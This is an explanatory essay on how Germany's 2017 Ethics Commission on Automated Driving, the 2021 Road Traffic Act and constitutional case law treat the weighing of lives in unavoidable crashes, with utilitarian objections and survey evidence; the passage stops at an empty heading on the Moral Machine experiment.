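# Germany's 2017 Ethics Commission on Automated Driving and the weighing of lives

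## The commission, its twenty rules and the law that followed

In the debate on automated driving, a dilemma situation is an unavoidable accident in which the vehicle can only determine which of two harms occurs. Suppose a car is on a hillside road and several children are playing in its path. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children, and would have to decide alone and on the spot. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a learning system has in effect already made that choice.

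*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by Germany's federal transport ministry (BMVI), is the English edition of a report by a German expert commission. Alexander Dobrindt, the minister at the time, had appointed the commission to work out ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving, and it presented its report on 20 June 2017. Rule 9 of the report's twenty rules forbids a car to choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution and forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021 the German parliament wrote part of this rule into the Road Traffic Act.

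### The commission and how it worked

The commission had fourteen members and first met on 30 September 2016. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Lawyers were the largest group and included a former federal public prosecutor. The car industry had two seats, one for Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs and one for Volkswagen's head of research and development. Other members included the president of the German automobile club ADAC, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations and Anton Losinger, a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The rest were philosophers, engineers and a specialist in technology assessment.

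The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin and divided the subject among five working groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg, chaired the group on unavoidable harm. The other groups covered data, the interaction between humans and machines, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The members took test drives in experimental vehicles, and in January 2017 they heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemma situations.

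The commission wrote its rules with cars at Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's scale of automation in mind. At Level 4, the driver can hand over the whole task under defined conditions, such as a certain type of road and range of speeds. At Level 5, the car drives itself everywhere. The members conceded that no car could yet reliably predict the consequences of a crash and compare possible outcomes.

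### The twenty rules

The commission numbered its rules without sorting them by subject. Grouped, they look like this:

| Subject | Rules | What the commission asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and licensing | 1, 2, 3, 14, 18, 19 | Safety as the first purpose; a licence only if automated driving promises less harm than human driving; state approval and monitoring; protection against hacking; self-learning systems only where they make driving safer; a "safe condition" that the car reaches by itself in an emergency |
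| Unavoidable accidents | 5, 7, 8, 9 | Design that keeps dilemma situations from arising; people before animals and property; caution about programming decisions of life against life; limits on how a car may choose between people |
| Responsibility | 10, 11, 12 | A shift of accountability from drivers to manufacturers, operators and public bodies; a duty to keep improving cars already on the road; public information and independent review of programming guidelines |
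| Data | 13, 15 | No central control of all traffic unless it safely excludes total surveillance; owners and users who decide about their own vehicle data |
| Human control | 4, 6, 16, 17, 20 | Freedom of choice; doubts about any legal duty to use automated cars; clarity at every moment about who is driving; no abrupt handovers; instruction in driving schools |

Rules 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 bear on the weighing of lives, and the official English translation is sometimes imprecise at important points. In the German edition, the BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), rule 2 puts the protection of *Menschen* (human beings) before all other *Nützlichkeitserwägungen* (considerations of usefulness), which would include convenience and saved time. The rule ranks people's safety above the other benefits of automated driving and does not directly address whether five people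 outweigh one. The English version puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". A reader who knows some moral philosophy will take that as a verdict on utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best total outcome, counting each person's welfare equally, but the German wording gives little support to that reading.

The rest of rule 2 allows automated driving to be licensed only if it promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. This condition compares total harm, and a utilitarian would accept it.

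Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design cars so that critical situations do not arise. The commission wanted them to use every means available: confining cars to traffic environments they can handle, better sensors and brakes, signals to people at risk, and "intelligent" road infrastructure. It also wanted cars to drive defensively to protect vulnerable road users. The German text of the rule defines a dilemma situation more strictly than ordinary usage does, as one in which the car faces two evils that are *nicht abwägungsfähig*, incapable of being weighed against each other. Elsewhere in the report, the commission used the term more broadly for any case in which the car must bring about one of two evils, even if one is damage to property and the other is injury to a person.

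Rule 7 covers that mixed case by giving human life top priority in any balancing of legally protected interests, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. The commission itself noted that damage to property can also lead to injuries, for example when a damaged road tanker spills oil or the power grid of a whole city region fails. Software that consistently minimised injury would have to forecast such effects. The commission still adopted the simple priority because it judged that this rule offers the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases and that engineers can build it, while they cannot build the more refined alternative. It added that where no person is at risk, protecting highly developed animals should take priority over avoiding ordinary damage to property.

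Rule 8 covers what the commission called genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. These depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. The commission concluded that they cannot be "clearly standardized", in the wording of the English text (the German *normierbar* is closer to "capable of being put into a rule"), or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond doubt. A court may find afterwards that a driver who killed one person to save others acted unlawfully but without guilt, and the commission saw no ready way to turn such retrospective judgments into code. It did not impose a complete ban on manufacturers providing for these cases. It asked for an independent public agency, perhaps a federal bureau for accidents involving automated vehicles, to process the lessons learned systematically.

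### The four sentences of rule 9

Rule 9 is only four sentences long, and they do not all point the same way.

It first states that in an unavoidable accident, any distinction by personal features (age, sex, or physical or mental constitution) is "strictly prohibited". The German word translated as "distinction" is *Qualifizierung*, which is closer to classing or grading people than to telling them apart. The ban applies only once the accident has become unavoidable. Until then, rule 5 calls for cars to take special care around vulnerable road users, which they could hardly do without detecting that someone is on foot or on a bicycle. Exactly which characteristics count as personal features is disputed.

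The commission then banned offsetting victims, that is, treating the survival of others as compensation for one person's death. The German word for offsetting, *Aufrechnung*, is also the term in German private law for setting one debt off against another. The commission attached no exceptions to the ban and listed no examples.

The next sentence is more permissive: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The commission meant a setting fixed in advance that lowers the expected number of people hurt, without knowing who they will be. The German wording, *kann vertretbar sein*, is equally tentative. A manufacturer may be able to defend such a setting, but the rule does not require anyone to install one. The hardest question about rule 9 is how this permission fits with the ban on offsetting, and the commission admitted in section 1.6 of its report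 that it had not reached a consensus in every respect.

The rule ends by forbidding those who took part in creating the traffic risk from sacrificing non-involved parties, meaning people who did not take part. The commission did not specify who counts as non-involved. In a comment in section 1.7, the members also declined to impose on the user of a car any duty to give up his or her own life for others, so self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of innocent people. The two statements are in tension in the hillside road case, at least if children playing in the road count as non-involved.

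### From the report to the Road Traffic Act

Within about two months, in August 2017, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) sent parliament an action plan with the report attached. Its summary of rule 9 is slightly stricter than the original, because it makes the permission depend on the three prohibitions, whereas the commission had placed its four sentences side by side. The government wrote that general programming to reduce injuries could be defensible provided that it kept to "these narrow conditions", meaning the bans on using personal features, offsetting victims and sacrificing non-involved parties.

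Seven measures followed. One was to continue and deepen the study of dilemma situations and to prepare for a public institution to accompany that work. Another concerned the scenario catalogue that the commission had recommended as a basis for common standards. The last and most ambitious was a legal framework for programming cars that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. The government listed three principles: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, avoiding injury always comes before avoiding damage to property, and classing people by personal features is inadmissible. It no longer mentioned offsetting or the number of victims.

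At that point German law covered only cars with a driver. An amendment on highly and fully automated driving had come into force on 21 June 2017, the day after the commission presented its report. The amendment let drivers turn their attention away from the road but required them to stay ready to take over. It contained no rule for dilemma situations.

In March 2021 the government followed with a bill on driverless cars, which became the Act on Autonomous Driving (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). Parliament adopted it with some changes on 20 May 2021 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The Bundestag's research service later described Germany as an international pioneer in legislating for automated and autonomous driving.

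The Act allows Level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver in operating areas that an authority has approved. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside and approve certain manoeuvres, but need not watch it constantly. The government was thinking of shuttle buses, deliveries and trips between care homes and medical centres, and assumed that private citizens would not own the vehicles in the foreseeable future. The person inside would therefore usually be a passenger, with no more say over an emergency manoeuvre than a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

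The commission's influence is plainest in section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act. The wording now in force appears in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official online edition of the Act, named after the year of the original law. Every driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system, and the Act makes three demands of it:

- (a) its design must aim at avoiding and reducing damage;
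- (b) if harm to one or another legally protected interest is unavoidable, it must take account of the importance of those interests, and the protection of human life has the highest priority;
- (c) if danger to one or another human life is unavoidable, it must not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics.

In its reasons for the bill, the federal government expressly linked the clause to the commission's findings and cited rule 7. It also named the constitutional provisions that any such rule must respect, Article 1(1) of the Basic Law on human dignity and Article 2(2) on life and physical integrity. The Act does not list the personal characteristics, but the reasons repeat the examples from rule 9 and introduce them with *etwa* ("for instance"), which suggests that the list is open.

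The government also explained that it had not regulated dilemmas case by case because any list of concrete situations would remain incomplete. It considered an abstract rule more suitable as a framework for programming. This is in tension with rule 8, where the commission doubted that judgements about life against life could take the form of abstract rules. The two positions are compatible mainly because the statutory rule is so limited. When there are lives on both sides, it excludes one kind of reason for choosing between them and leaves the rest of the choice open.

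Letter (b) is looser than the 2017 action plan, which put avoiding any injury before avoiding any damage to property. The Act expressly prioritizes only human life and otherwise requires the system to consider how important each interest is. That leaves some room to take account of cases like the oil tanker and the power grid.

The Act does not mention the number of victims. Letter (c) does not cover software that steers towards one person to spare five, because such software does not weight anyone by personal characteristics. A manufacturer's lawyer might even defend the software by citing letter (a), which requires the reduction of damage, although the government did not say it meant the phrase this way. The ban on offsetting would be the obvious obstacle, but parliament did not include it in the clause. Whether the constitution imposes such a ban anyway is a separate question.

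### The ordinance of 2022 and the changes of 2026

In June 2022 an approval ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), added technical detail. It requires the vehicle to detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. The vehicle must then weigh the risks to all the interests at stake and predict how everything around it will move, assuming that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared. It must then brake or swerve in a way that fits both this assessment and the Act's three demands.

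Under an annex to the ordinance, if a vehicle could save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of the occupants. This goes further than rule 9 in one respect, because it covers other road users as well as non-involved parties, and so includes people who add to the traffic risk themselves. It is more modest in another respect, because it forbids a preference for the occupants without requiring a preference against them, so the car on the hillside road would not have to drive over the cliff to spare the children.

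The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, is largely responsible for enforcement. Manufacturers must give it a binding declaration that their vehicles meet the requirements of section 1e(2), and on request they must give it access to software and algorithms. An official could therefore look for a forbidden weighting in the code, at least where the code would show one. The Act also requires vehicle keepers to store data on accidents and near-accidents, and allows the authority to share non-personal data with universities and public bodies for accident research. This meets part of what the commission wanted in rule 8, though the Act gives the work to the licensing authority rather than an independent investigator.

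Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act again in 2026. Most of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) concerned other matters, such as digital driving licences and parking checks. The Bundestag passed the bill with changes in March, and the resulting Act is dated 12 May 2026. It updated some terms for cars with a driver, and its changes to the approval ordinance affect permits for test vehicles. Letters (a) to (c) still have the wording the government proposed in March 2021.

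Under the amendment, a manufacturer of driverless vehicles no longer needs the German operating permit if it holds a type approval under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, or a comparable approval under other rules that apply in Germany. The amendment left in place a separate condition in the same paragraph, the duty to meet the technical requirements of section 1e(2). As the Act is worded, a vehicle with European approval must therefore still satisfy the three demands before it may drive itself on a German road.

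## The case from human dignity against weighing lives

Although the Road Traffic Act does not forbid a car to kill one person in order to spare five, the constitution may. The commission leaned that way, and its main authority was a judgment about hijacked aircraft that the Federal Constitutional Court delivered in February 2006. (Di Fabio was a judge there at the time, but he was not one of the eight who signed it.)

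### Dignity, life and the object formula

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 2(2) gives everyone a right to life but allows parliament to limit that right by statute, which is why German police may shoot a hostage-taker dead if nothing else will save the hostage. The dignity guarantee has no such limitation clause. Oliver Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, calls it "a truly sharp weapon". A measure that violates dignity is unconstitutional however much good it would do. Parliament cannot change this by amending the constitution, because Article 79(3) protects dignity from amendment.

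The usual test for a violation of dignity is the object formula, which dates from the 1950s and under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm"; von Ungern-Sternberg 2019) quotes a common version that also forbids reducing anyone to a mere means or to a *vertretbare Größe*, a replaceable quantity. German private law uses the same adjective for interchangeable goods such as grain. Money is also replaceable in this sense, which is why people can offset debts. But someone who dies so that five others can live gets nothing back from their survival, and counting the result as a gain of four lives treats all six people as interchangeable units.

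Hilgendorf (2017), who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, argues in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* that even 100,000 lives cannot outweigh one, and that killing one person to save the many would remain unlawful. He traces the idea to a deliberate choice after 1945. The experts who drafted the Basic Law at Herrenchiemsee wanted to open it by saying that the state exists for the sake of human beings, and not human beings for the sake of the state. The Nazi slogan had been "You are nothing, your people is everything". Hilgendorf concedes that this view of the individual has a particular European history, but replies that an idea can be valid beyond the place it came from, and that Article 1 has in any case made it binding in Germany. The second reply is enough for a German judge, but it gives someone outside Germany no reason to agree.

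### The Aviation Security Act judgment

The law was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a smaller incident in Germany. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demand was met.

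Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, in force from January 2005, allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and if only force could stop it. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft. The provision made no exception for planes with passengers. Six people who flew often brought a constitutional complaint, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void.

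One ground was that the federation had no power to use military weapons in domestic disaster relief. As Lepsius points out, the Court could have stopped there. But parliament could have fixed that defect by amending the constitution, and the judges went on to identify another that it could not fix.

The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people aboard a hijacked plane can neither leave nor influence what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and the state would do the same by shooting the plane down, because it would kill them "as a means to save others". By deciding on its own whether they live, the state would also deny them the value that everyone has simply as a human being.

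The Court's claim that the passengers are used as a "means" is open to objection. Their deaths do nothing to save the people on the ground, since shooting down an empty plane would save just as many, and many moral philosophers would call the deaths a side effect. The Court's argument still holds if it rests on its other point, that the state is disposing of the life of someone who did nothing to cause the danger and cannot escape it. This is also the version that matters for cars, because when a car swerves away from a group and hits a pedestrian on the pavement, the pedestrian's death does nothing to save the group either.

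The judges were also troubled by how little anyone would know during a hijacking. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that interceptor crews see very little of what happens on board and that the hijackers' intentions can only be guessed at until the end. The Court found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the Court would have struck down the provision even if better information had been available.

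The Court then dealt with the replies on the law's behalf:

- **The passengers consented by boarding.** The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They were doomed anyway.** The constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains. Usually nobody can be sure that the passengers are doomed, either.
- **They had become part of the weapon.** This describes the victims as part of a thing, which is exactly what the object formula forbids.
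- **They owed the community a sacrifice.** The Court left open whether such a duty could ever exist. It could arise at most against attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, and section 14(3) was about other dangers.
- **The state had to protect the people on the ground.** It does have that duty, and normally a wide choice of how to fulfil it, but only by constitutional means. The passengers have a claim to the same protection.

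The judges had no substantive objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one with only attackers aboard. An attacker who bears the consequences of his own decision is treated as a responsible person, and he can save himself at any moment by turning away. In *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke* ("The Weakness of the Constitutional State Is Its Strength"), a case note that largely defends the result, Reimer (2006) observes that the state does weigh lives against lives in this situation, and may do so. The judgment therefore protects people who are not responsible for the danger, but it allows lives to be weighed in some contexts.

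### From the aircraft to the car

In section 1.6 of its report, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that a modern constitutional state has few absolute prohibitions, and gave the ban on torturing people in custody as an example. It put the ban on sacrificing innocent people in the same class. That ban is the basis of the prohibitions in rule 9, and the commission took the rule against offsetting victims against one another to mean that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several. The law also may not oblige anyone to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them. The commission classed killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong "without exception".

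The commission knew that lawyers and philosophers disputed the judgment, but still advised lawmakers to follow it. It treated decisions programmed in advance as a different case because nobody can know at that point who the victims will be.

Hilgendorf illustrates the ban on offsetting with a case. Three badly injured people lie on the road after an accident, and a fourth has dragged himself to the verge and leans against a post. An automated car approaches too fast to stop. If it stays on course, it kills the three, and if it swerves, it kills the man at the post. Hilgendorf holds that both killings would be unlawful and that the software should not swerve, because the three were already in danger and swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the expense of someone who was safe. If all four had been in the same danger from the start, he would want the car to kill as few as possible.

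Von Ungern-Sternberg objects that letting events run their course is also a decision against the three. She notes that modern societies do not simply accept fate in other areas. Her objection is stronger for software than for a startled driver, because somebody has to write the instruction to stay on course. Hilgendorf rejects the easiest defence, that driving straight on is a mere omission, because on that view most people who run someone over would only have failed to steer away. His argument therefore depends entirely on where the danger was heading before the car "decided", and he admits that common morality is not quite clear on this point.

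### Unlawful, but perhaps not culpable

Rule 8 adds an argument from criminal law. German courts ask separately whether a killing was unlawful and whether the killer is to blame for it. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act in an emergency is lawful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. Hilgendorf explains that a human driver who swerved into the man at the post could not rely on this, because three lives do not count for more than one. The killing would be unlawful, but the driver might still have an excuse. Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and lawyers have developed an unwritten excuse for those who kill to save strangers.

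In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel illustrated this excuse with a runaway goods wagon that is about to hit a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, Welzel's real concern was to spare doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and who claimed after the war that they had given up some patients to save many more. The excuse is now widely accepted in principle, but the prevailing view is probably that it applies only if the people killed and the people saved were in the same danger. That was not true of the workers on the siding, and it is not true of the man at the post. The commission wrote that a driver who kills to save others "would not necessarily be acting culpably", which may be generous to a driver who steers at a bystander.

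The distinction between unlawful and culpable also matters to the person about to die, because nobody has to tolerate an unlawful attack on his life. The man at the post may defend himself, and Hilgendorf extends this right to defence against a driverless car. That defence would usually fall under section 34, because self-defence law requires a human attacker.

A programmer cannot simply copy what a court would excuse. An excuse is a concession to a person under extreme pressure, and a judge grants it after looking at what that driver saw and had time to consider. A programmer works long before the accident, without that pressure, and writes for every car of the model, so there is nothing to excuse. The program would need a justification, a general statement that killing one person to save several is right, and German law does not recognize such a justification. This is the best argument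 in rule 8, and better sensors would not weaken it.

The aircraft judgment has the same structure. The Federal Constitutional Court decided only that parliament may not declare it lawful in advance to shoot down a plane, and left open how criminal law would treat someone who ordered it anyway. *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, defends this approach, arguing that an official who gives such an order should have to face her conscience and the consequences without a statute to rely on.

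Software has no conscience, though, and a car without an instruction for the three injured people will still do whatever its ordinary collision software makes it do. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that the law already sets general rules about life and death, such as the criteria for allocating donor organs. The comparison shows that an abstract rule about who lives is not automatically an insult to dignity, but it is imperfect because a patient who never receives a kidney dies of an illness, while the man at the post would die because of the rule.

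The commission also had to explain how manufacturers could sell cars that will sometimes cause a "wrong". It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. Hilgendorf had used the same comparison a few months earlier. He calls this permitted risk, which limits the care the law demands of manufacturers but does not make the death lawful. Another criminal lawyer, Armin Engländer, had objected that permitted risk covers only harm that the person acting could not prevent, whereas different programming would easily have prevented this harm. Hilgendorf answered that this is true of the manufacturer but not of the car's user, and that Engländer himself accepts permitted risk for manufacturers under certain conditions. The airbag comparison is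 still weakest where the code determines who gets hit, because engineers don't design airbags to injure one person instead of another.

### The hillside road and the passenger

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving used its example of the car that must either go over the cliff or hit the children to ask whether technology may take such decisions in advance at all, and left the example itself unsolved. Human drivers decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of dying. A programmer might choose what most people would call the correct course, but the decision would still be somebody else's, made in general terms and without any feel for the situation. The commission warned that people would eventually no longer be autonomous in matters of life and death. They would live or die by rules that others had made, and the state might come to prescribe the right choice.

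This is a good reason to let people decide about their own lives, but not to let the driver decide about the children's lives, because the children have no say whoever is steering.

The commission rejected any duty on a car's user to die for others because it considered such a duty incompatible with individual dignity. If the children on the hillside road count as non-involved parties, that position conflicts with the ban on sacrificing such parties, because the car can spare the children only by going over the cliff.

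The two principles do not contradict each other if "sacrifice" is read narrowly. A car that swerves onto the pavement to save its passenger sacrifices the pedestrian there. A car that stays on the road and brakes as hard as it can has not sacrificed anyone in this sense, even if it fails to stop in time and children playing on the carriageway die. Counting those children as involved in the traffic risk would also remove the contradiction, but this is a worse solution because it sounds harsh and the commission never said it.

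Hilgendorf comes close to this reading. He sees no duty to steer a car into a concrete pillar to spare people lying on the road, even if they outnumber the occupants. He makes an exception if everyone is already in the same danger. If the car is heading for a broken-down lorry full of explosives, and the blast would kill the car's driver and the three people in the lorry, the car should try to swerve, even at grave risk to its driver. Hilgendorf also writes that software may protect the occupants under all circumstances. Taken alone, that sentence would permit the swerve onto the pavement, which his objection to redistributing the chances of survival seems to rule out.

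Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that an automated car should give its occupants no priority when saving them would kill someone else. In her example, a lorry has strayed into the car's lane, and the car can save its passenger only by running down a pedestrian at the roadside. Criminal law may excuse people who kill to save themselves, but the passenger of an automated car, like someone on a train or an airliner, neither drives nor makes decisions. Nobody in the car is acting out of fear, so that excuse does not apply, and the passenger and the pedestrian have an equal right to life. This is the stronger position for the vehicles that German law now licenses, and the 2022 ordinance also gives occupants no priority.

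### The critics, and the private carmaker

The commission cited Josef Isensee, one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers, among the opponents of the aircraft judgment. He accused the Court of making dignity absolute for the people on the plane by ignoring the dignity of the people on the ground. In his view, the judgment lets the hijackers proceed and requires the state, whose first purpose is its citizens' safety, to stay blameless by doing nothing. He argued that the hijackers had in fact made the passengers part of the weapon, and that doing so by force made the danger no smaller.

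Reimer gives the standard answer, that the right to life both forbids the state to kill and obliges it to protect life, and that the prohibition prevails when the two conflict. The prohibition requires one specific thing of the state, whereas the state can fulfil a duty to protect in many ways. Defenders of the law had cited the kidnapping of Hanns Martin Schleyer, in which the Court ruled that the government could refuse to exchange prisoners for him. Reimer replies that the terrorists killed Schleyer, while the state had at most failed to prevent it. He also notes that the people aboard the plane are known individuals, while nobody can yet say who on the ground would die.

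Other writers find the ranking less obvious. *Hijacked Airplanes*, an article that draws on moral philosophy and constitutional theory, concludes that a private person who brought down the plane would commit an excusable wrong. It argues that state officials face a conflict between the right not to be killed and the right to protection, and that they may save the greater number because arguments about rights cannot resolve this conflict. Lepsius instead criticized the Court for having read the right to life together with dignity for decades, which turned a right that parliament may limit into one that it may not. He thought the 2006 judgment had quietly separated the two again. Manuel Ladiges, in *Comment*, replied that Lepsius had misread the Court in certain respects. The judgment's text contradicts Lepsius on the separation, since the judges called life "the vital basis of human dignity"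 and relied on both constitutional articles.

Isensee's criticism is much weaker when applied to road traffic, because the man at the post is not doomed and is not part of the danger. Someone who thinks the Court was wrong about the plane can therefore still think that a car should not swerve into him. Reimer's argument is also somewhat weaker here, because at the moment of the accident the people on the road are as identifiable as the man beside it.

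This reasoning may not bind a carmaker, because Article 1(1) addresses the state and the Court was judging a statute that authorised soldiers to kill. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that dignity also has effects between private parties and that software which sorts victims by age would therefore be unlawful, although German commentators do not all describe those effects in the same way. The argument is stronger for licensing, because Rule 3 makes the state responsible for the safety of the systems it admits to the road. Although approving a car is very different from ordering a fighter pilot to fire, an authority that knowingly approved software designed to kill a bystander to save five others would come close to declaring such a killing permissible in advance, which the Court forbade.

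The state also has to protect each person's life against unlawful attacks by private parties, so it cannot leave crash software to the manufacturers. But it has wide discretion in fulfilling this duty, and von Ungern-Sternberg uses that point to argue against the ban on counting lives. She argues that a statute letting cars minimise deaths would not itself take anyone's life, but would distribute the risks of traffic the state already permits so as to protect as many lives as possible. This is persuasive from parliament's perspective, but for a bystander the same statute means that software may steer a car into him when he was otherwise in no danger.

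## The utilitarian case, and whether age or other personal features should count

In Hilgendorf's example of the three injured people on the road and the man at the post, a utilitarian would want the car to swerve. Utilitarians agree with the commission that every life has the same value, and they conclude from this that three deaths are worse than one. Hilgendorf would keep the car on course to protect the man at the post. He would presumably do the same if only one person were lying on the road, so a utilitarian can fairly object that the other two lives make no difference to his answer.

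Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher argued for a utilitarian approach to automated driving in 2016, the year the commission began its work. The commission listed Dieter Birnbacher, a philosopher from Düsseldorf, among the outside experts it heard, but he spoke about ethical issues that other new technologies had raised.

Like von Ungern-Sternberg, utilitarians deny that anyone can stay out of the choice, since instructing a car to stay in its lane has victims too. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, make a similar argument against the stricter reading of German criminal law. They think letting people die is a great sacrifice to make for keeping the law blameless, because car traffic, unlike shipwreck, happens every day.

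A car cannot know for certain who will die, so a utilitarian program would work with expected harm. For each manoeuvre, it would multiply the probability of hurting each person by the severity of the injury, add up the results and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Suppose one manoeuvre carries a 90% risk of killing a pedestrian, and another carries a 30% risk of killing each of two cyclists. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 0.6, so the program would steer towards the cyclists, even though that endangers more people.

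The dispute with Hilgendorf is narrower than it looks, because he too would save as many people as possible if all of them were in the same danger from the start. He might therefore answer the question about the two extra lives by saying that numbers matter among people who share a danger but do not justify moving it to someone outside the group. Utilitarians give no moral weight to where the danger was originally heading, so counting lives cannot settle the disagreement.

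### One setting for every car

If owners could choose how their cars behave in a dilemma, many would choose to protect themselves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that this freedom would leave everyone worse off and that the state should require the same ethics setting in all cars. They saw the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly but all would do better if they cooperated.

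Suppose, using invented numbers, that each owner has a yearly risk of 2 in a million of dying in a dilemma situation if all cars minimise total harm. An owner who switches to self-protection while everyone else keeps the harm-minimising setting cuts his own risk to 1 in a million. If everyone switches, each owner's risk is 3 in a million, and anyone who then goes back to minimising harm faces a risk of 4 in a million. Each owner therefore lowers his own risk by choosing self-protection, whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses it, they all face a risk of 3 in a million instead of 2. Even an owner who would gladly cooperate has a reason to protect himself, because he would face the highest risk if the others did so and he did not.

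This is a good argument against leaving the setting to owners, provided that self-protection harms other people more than it benefits the owner. It is a weaker argument for a utilitarian setting in particular, because a rule that every car must brake and stay in its lane would also end the race towards self-protection. Hilgendorf could accept such a rule in most cases.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, a reply to Gogoll and Müller, argues that cars should have no ethics setting. It rejects both personal and mandatory settings on utilitarian and duty-based grounds. Ordinary collision software would then determine who dies, although nobody would have chosen the victims according to a moral ranking, which matters a good deal to anyone who accepts the argument from dignity.

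For Germany's driverless vehicles, the 2022 ordinance has already removed the selfish option, without prescribing a utilitarian one instead.

### Passengers who approve but would not buy

Gogoll and Müller argued against a common view that nobody would use a car that might sacrifice them. The best-known evidence for that view came from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), in which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States.

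In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to approve of the sacrifice, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

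Participants also disliked the idea of the government enforcing the sacrifice. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concluded that a utilitarian rule might lead to more deaths than it prevented if it put people off a technology that would prevent a far larger number of ordinary accidents. A consistent utilitarian has to weigh that risk and might support cars that protect their passengers, at least for a time.

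The surveys measured people's stated views on cars they could not buy. They also apply only loosely to Germany's driverless shuttles, whose passengers do not own the vehicle and may never ask how it would behave in a crash.

### Years of life and other distinctions

The utilitarian argument so far has counted lives, but utilitarianism is a view about welfare, and younger people usually have more life ahead of them. A ten-year-old can expect roughly seventy more years and an eighty-year-old about nine. If the aim is to preserve as many years as possible, a car that must hit one of the two should spare the child.

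Counting remaining years can conflict with saving the greater number. Seven eighty-year-olds have about 63 years left between them, fewer than a ten-year-old has, so a car that counted only years would kill all seven to spare the child. Few people who want to protect children would go that far. Anyone who wants both age and numbers to count needs a rule for weighing one against the other, and the argument from remaining years does not provide one.

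A different argument for sparing the young is based on fairness. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours children could protect everyone in turn, during their own childhood. A rule that favours women over men would not protect everyone in this way. This is the best reason to treat age differently from the other personal features in rule 9, though such a rule would offer little to people who are already old when it takes effect. German constitutional law is also an obstacle, because the Aviation Security Act judgment requires equal protection for a life however little of it remains.

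Utilitarians can reject some distinctions that would save welfare in a single crash, because they can also count the effects of having the rule. If cars steered towards motorcyclists with helmets, who are more likely to survive, riders would have a reason not to wear them. Women live longer than men on average, but if cars steered towards men for that reason, the tiny gain in expected years of life would hardly make up for the resentment. A rule that disfavoured older people might frighten them off the streets, and a camera may mistake a short adult for a child.

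These are good reasons, but unlike the commission's ban on using personal features, they all depend on facts that could change. If cameras became reliable and older people turned out not to mind, a utilitarian would have to reconsider a preference for the young.

### The Moral Machine experiment

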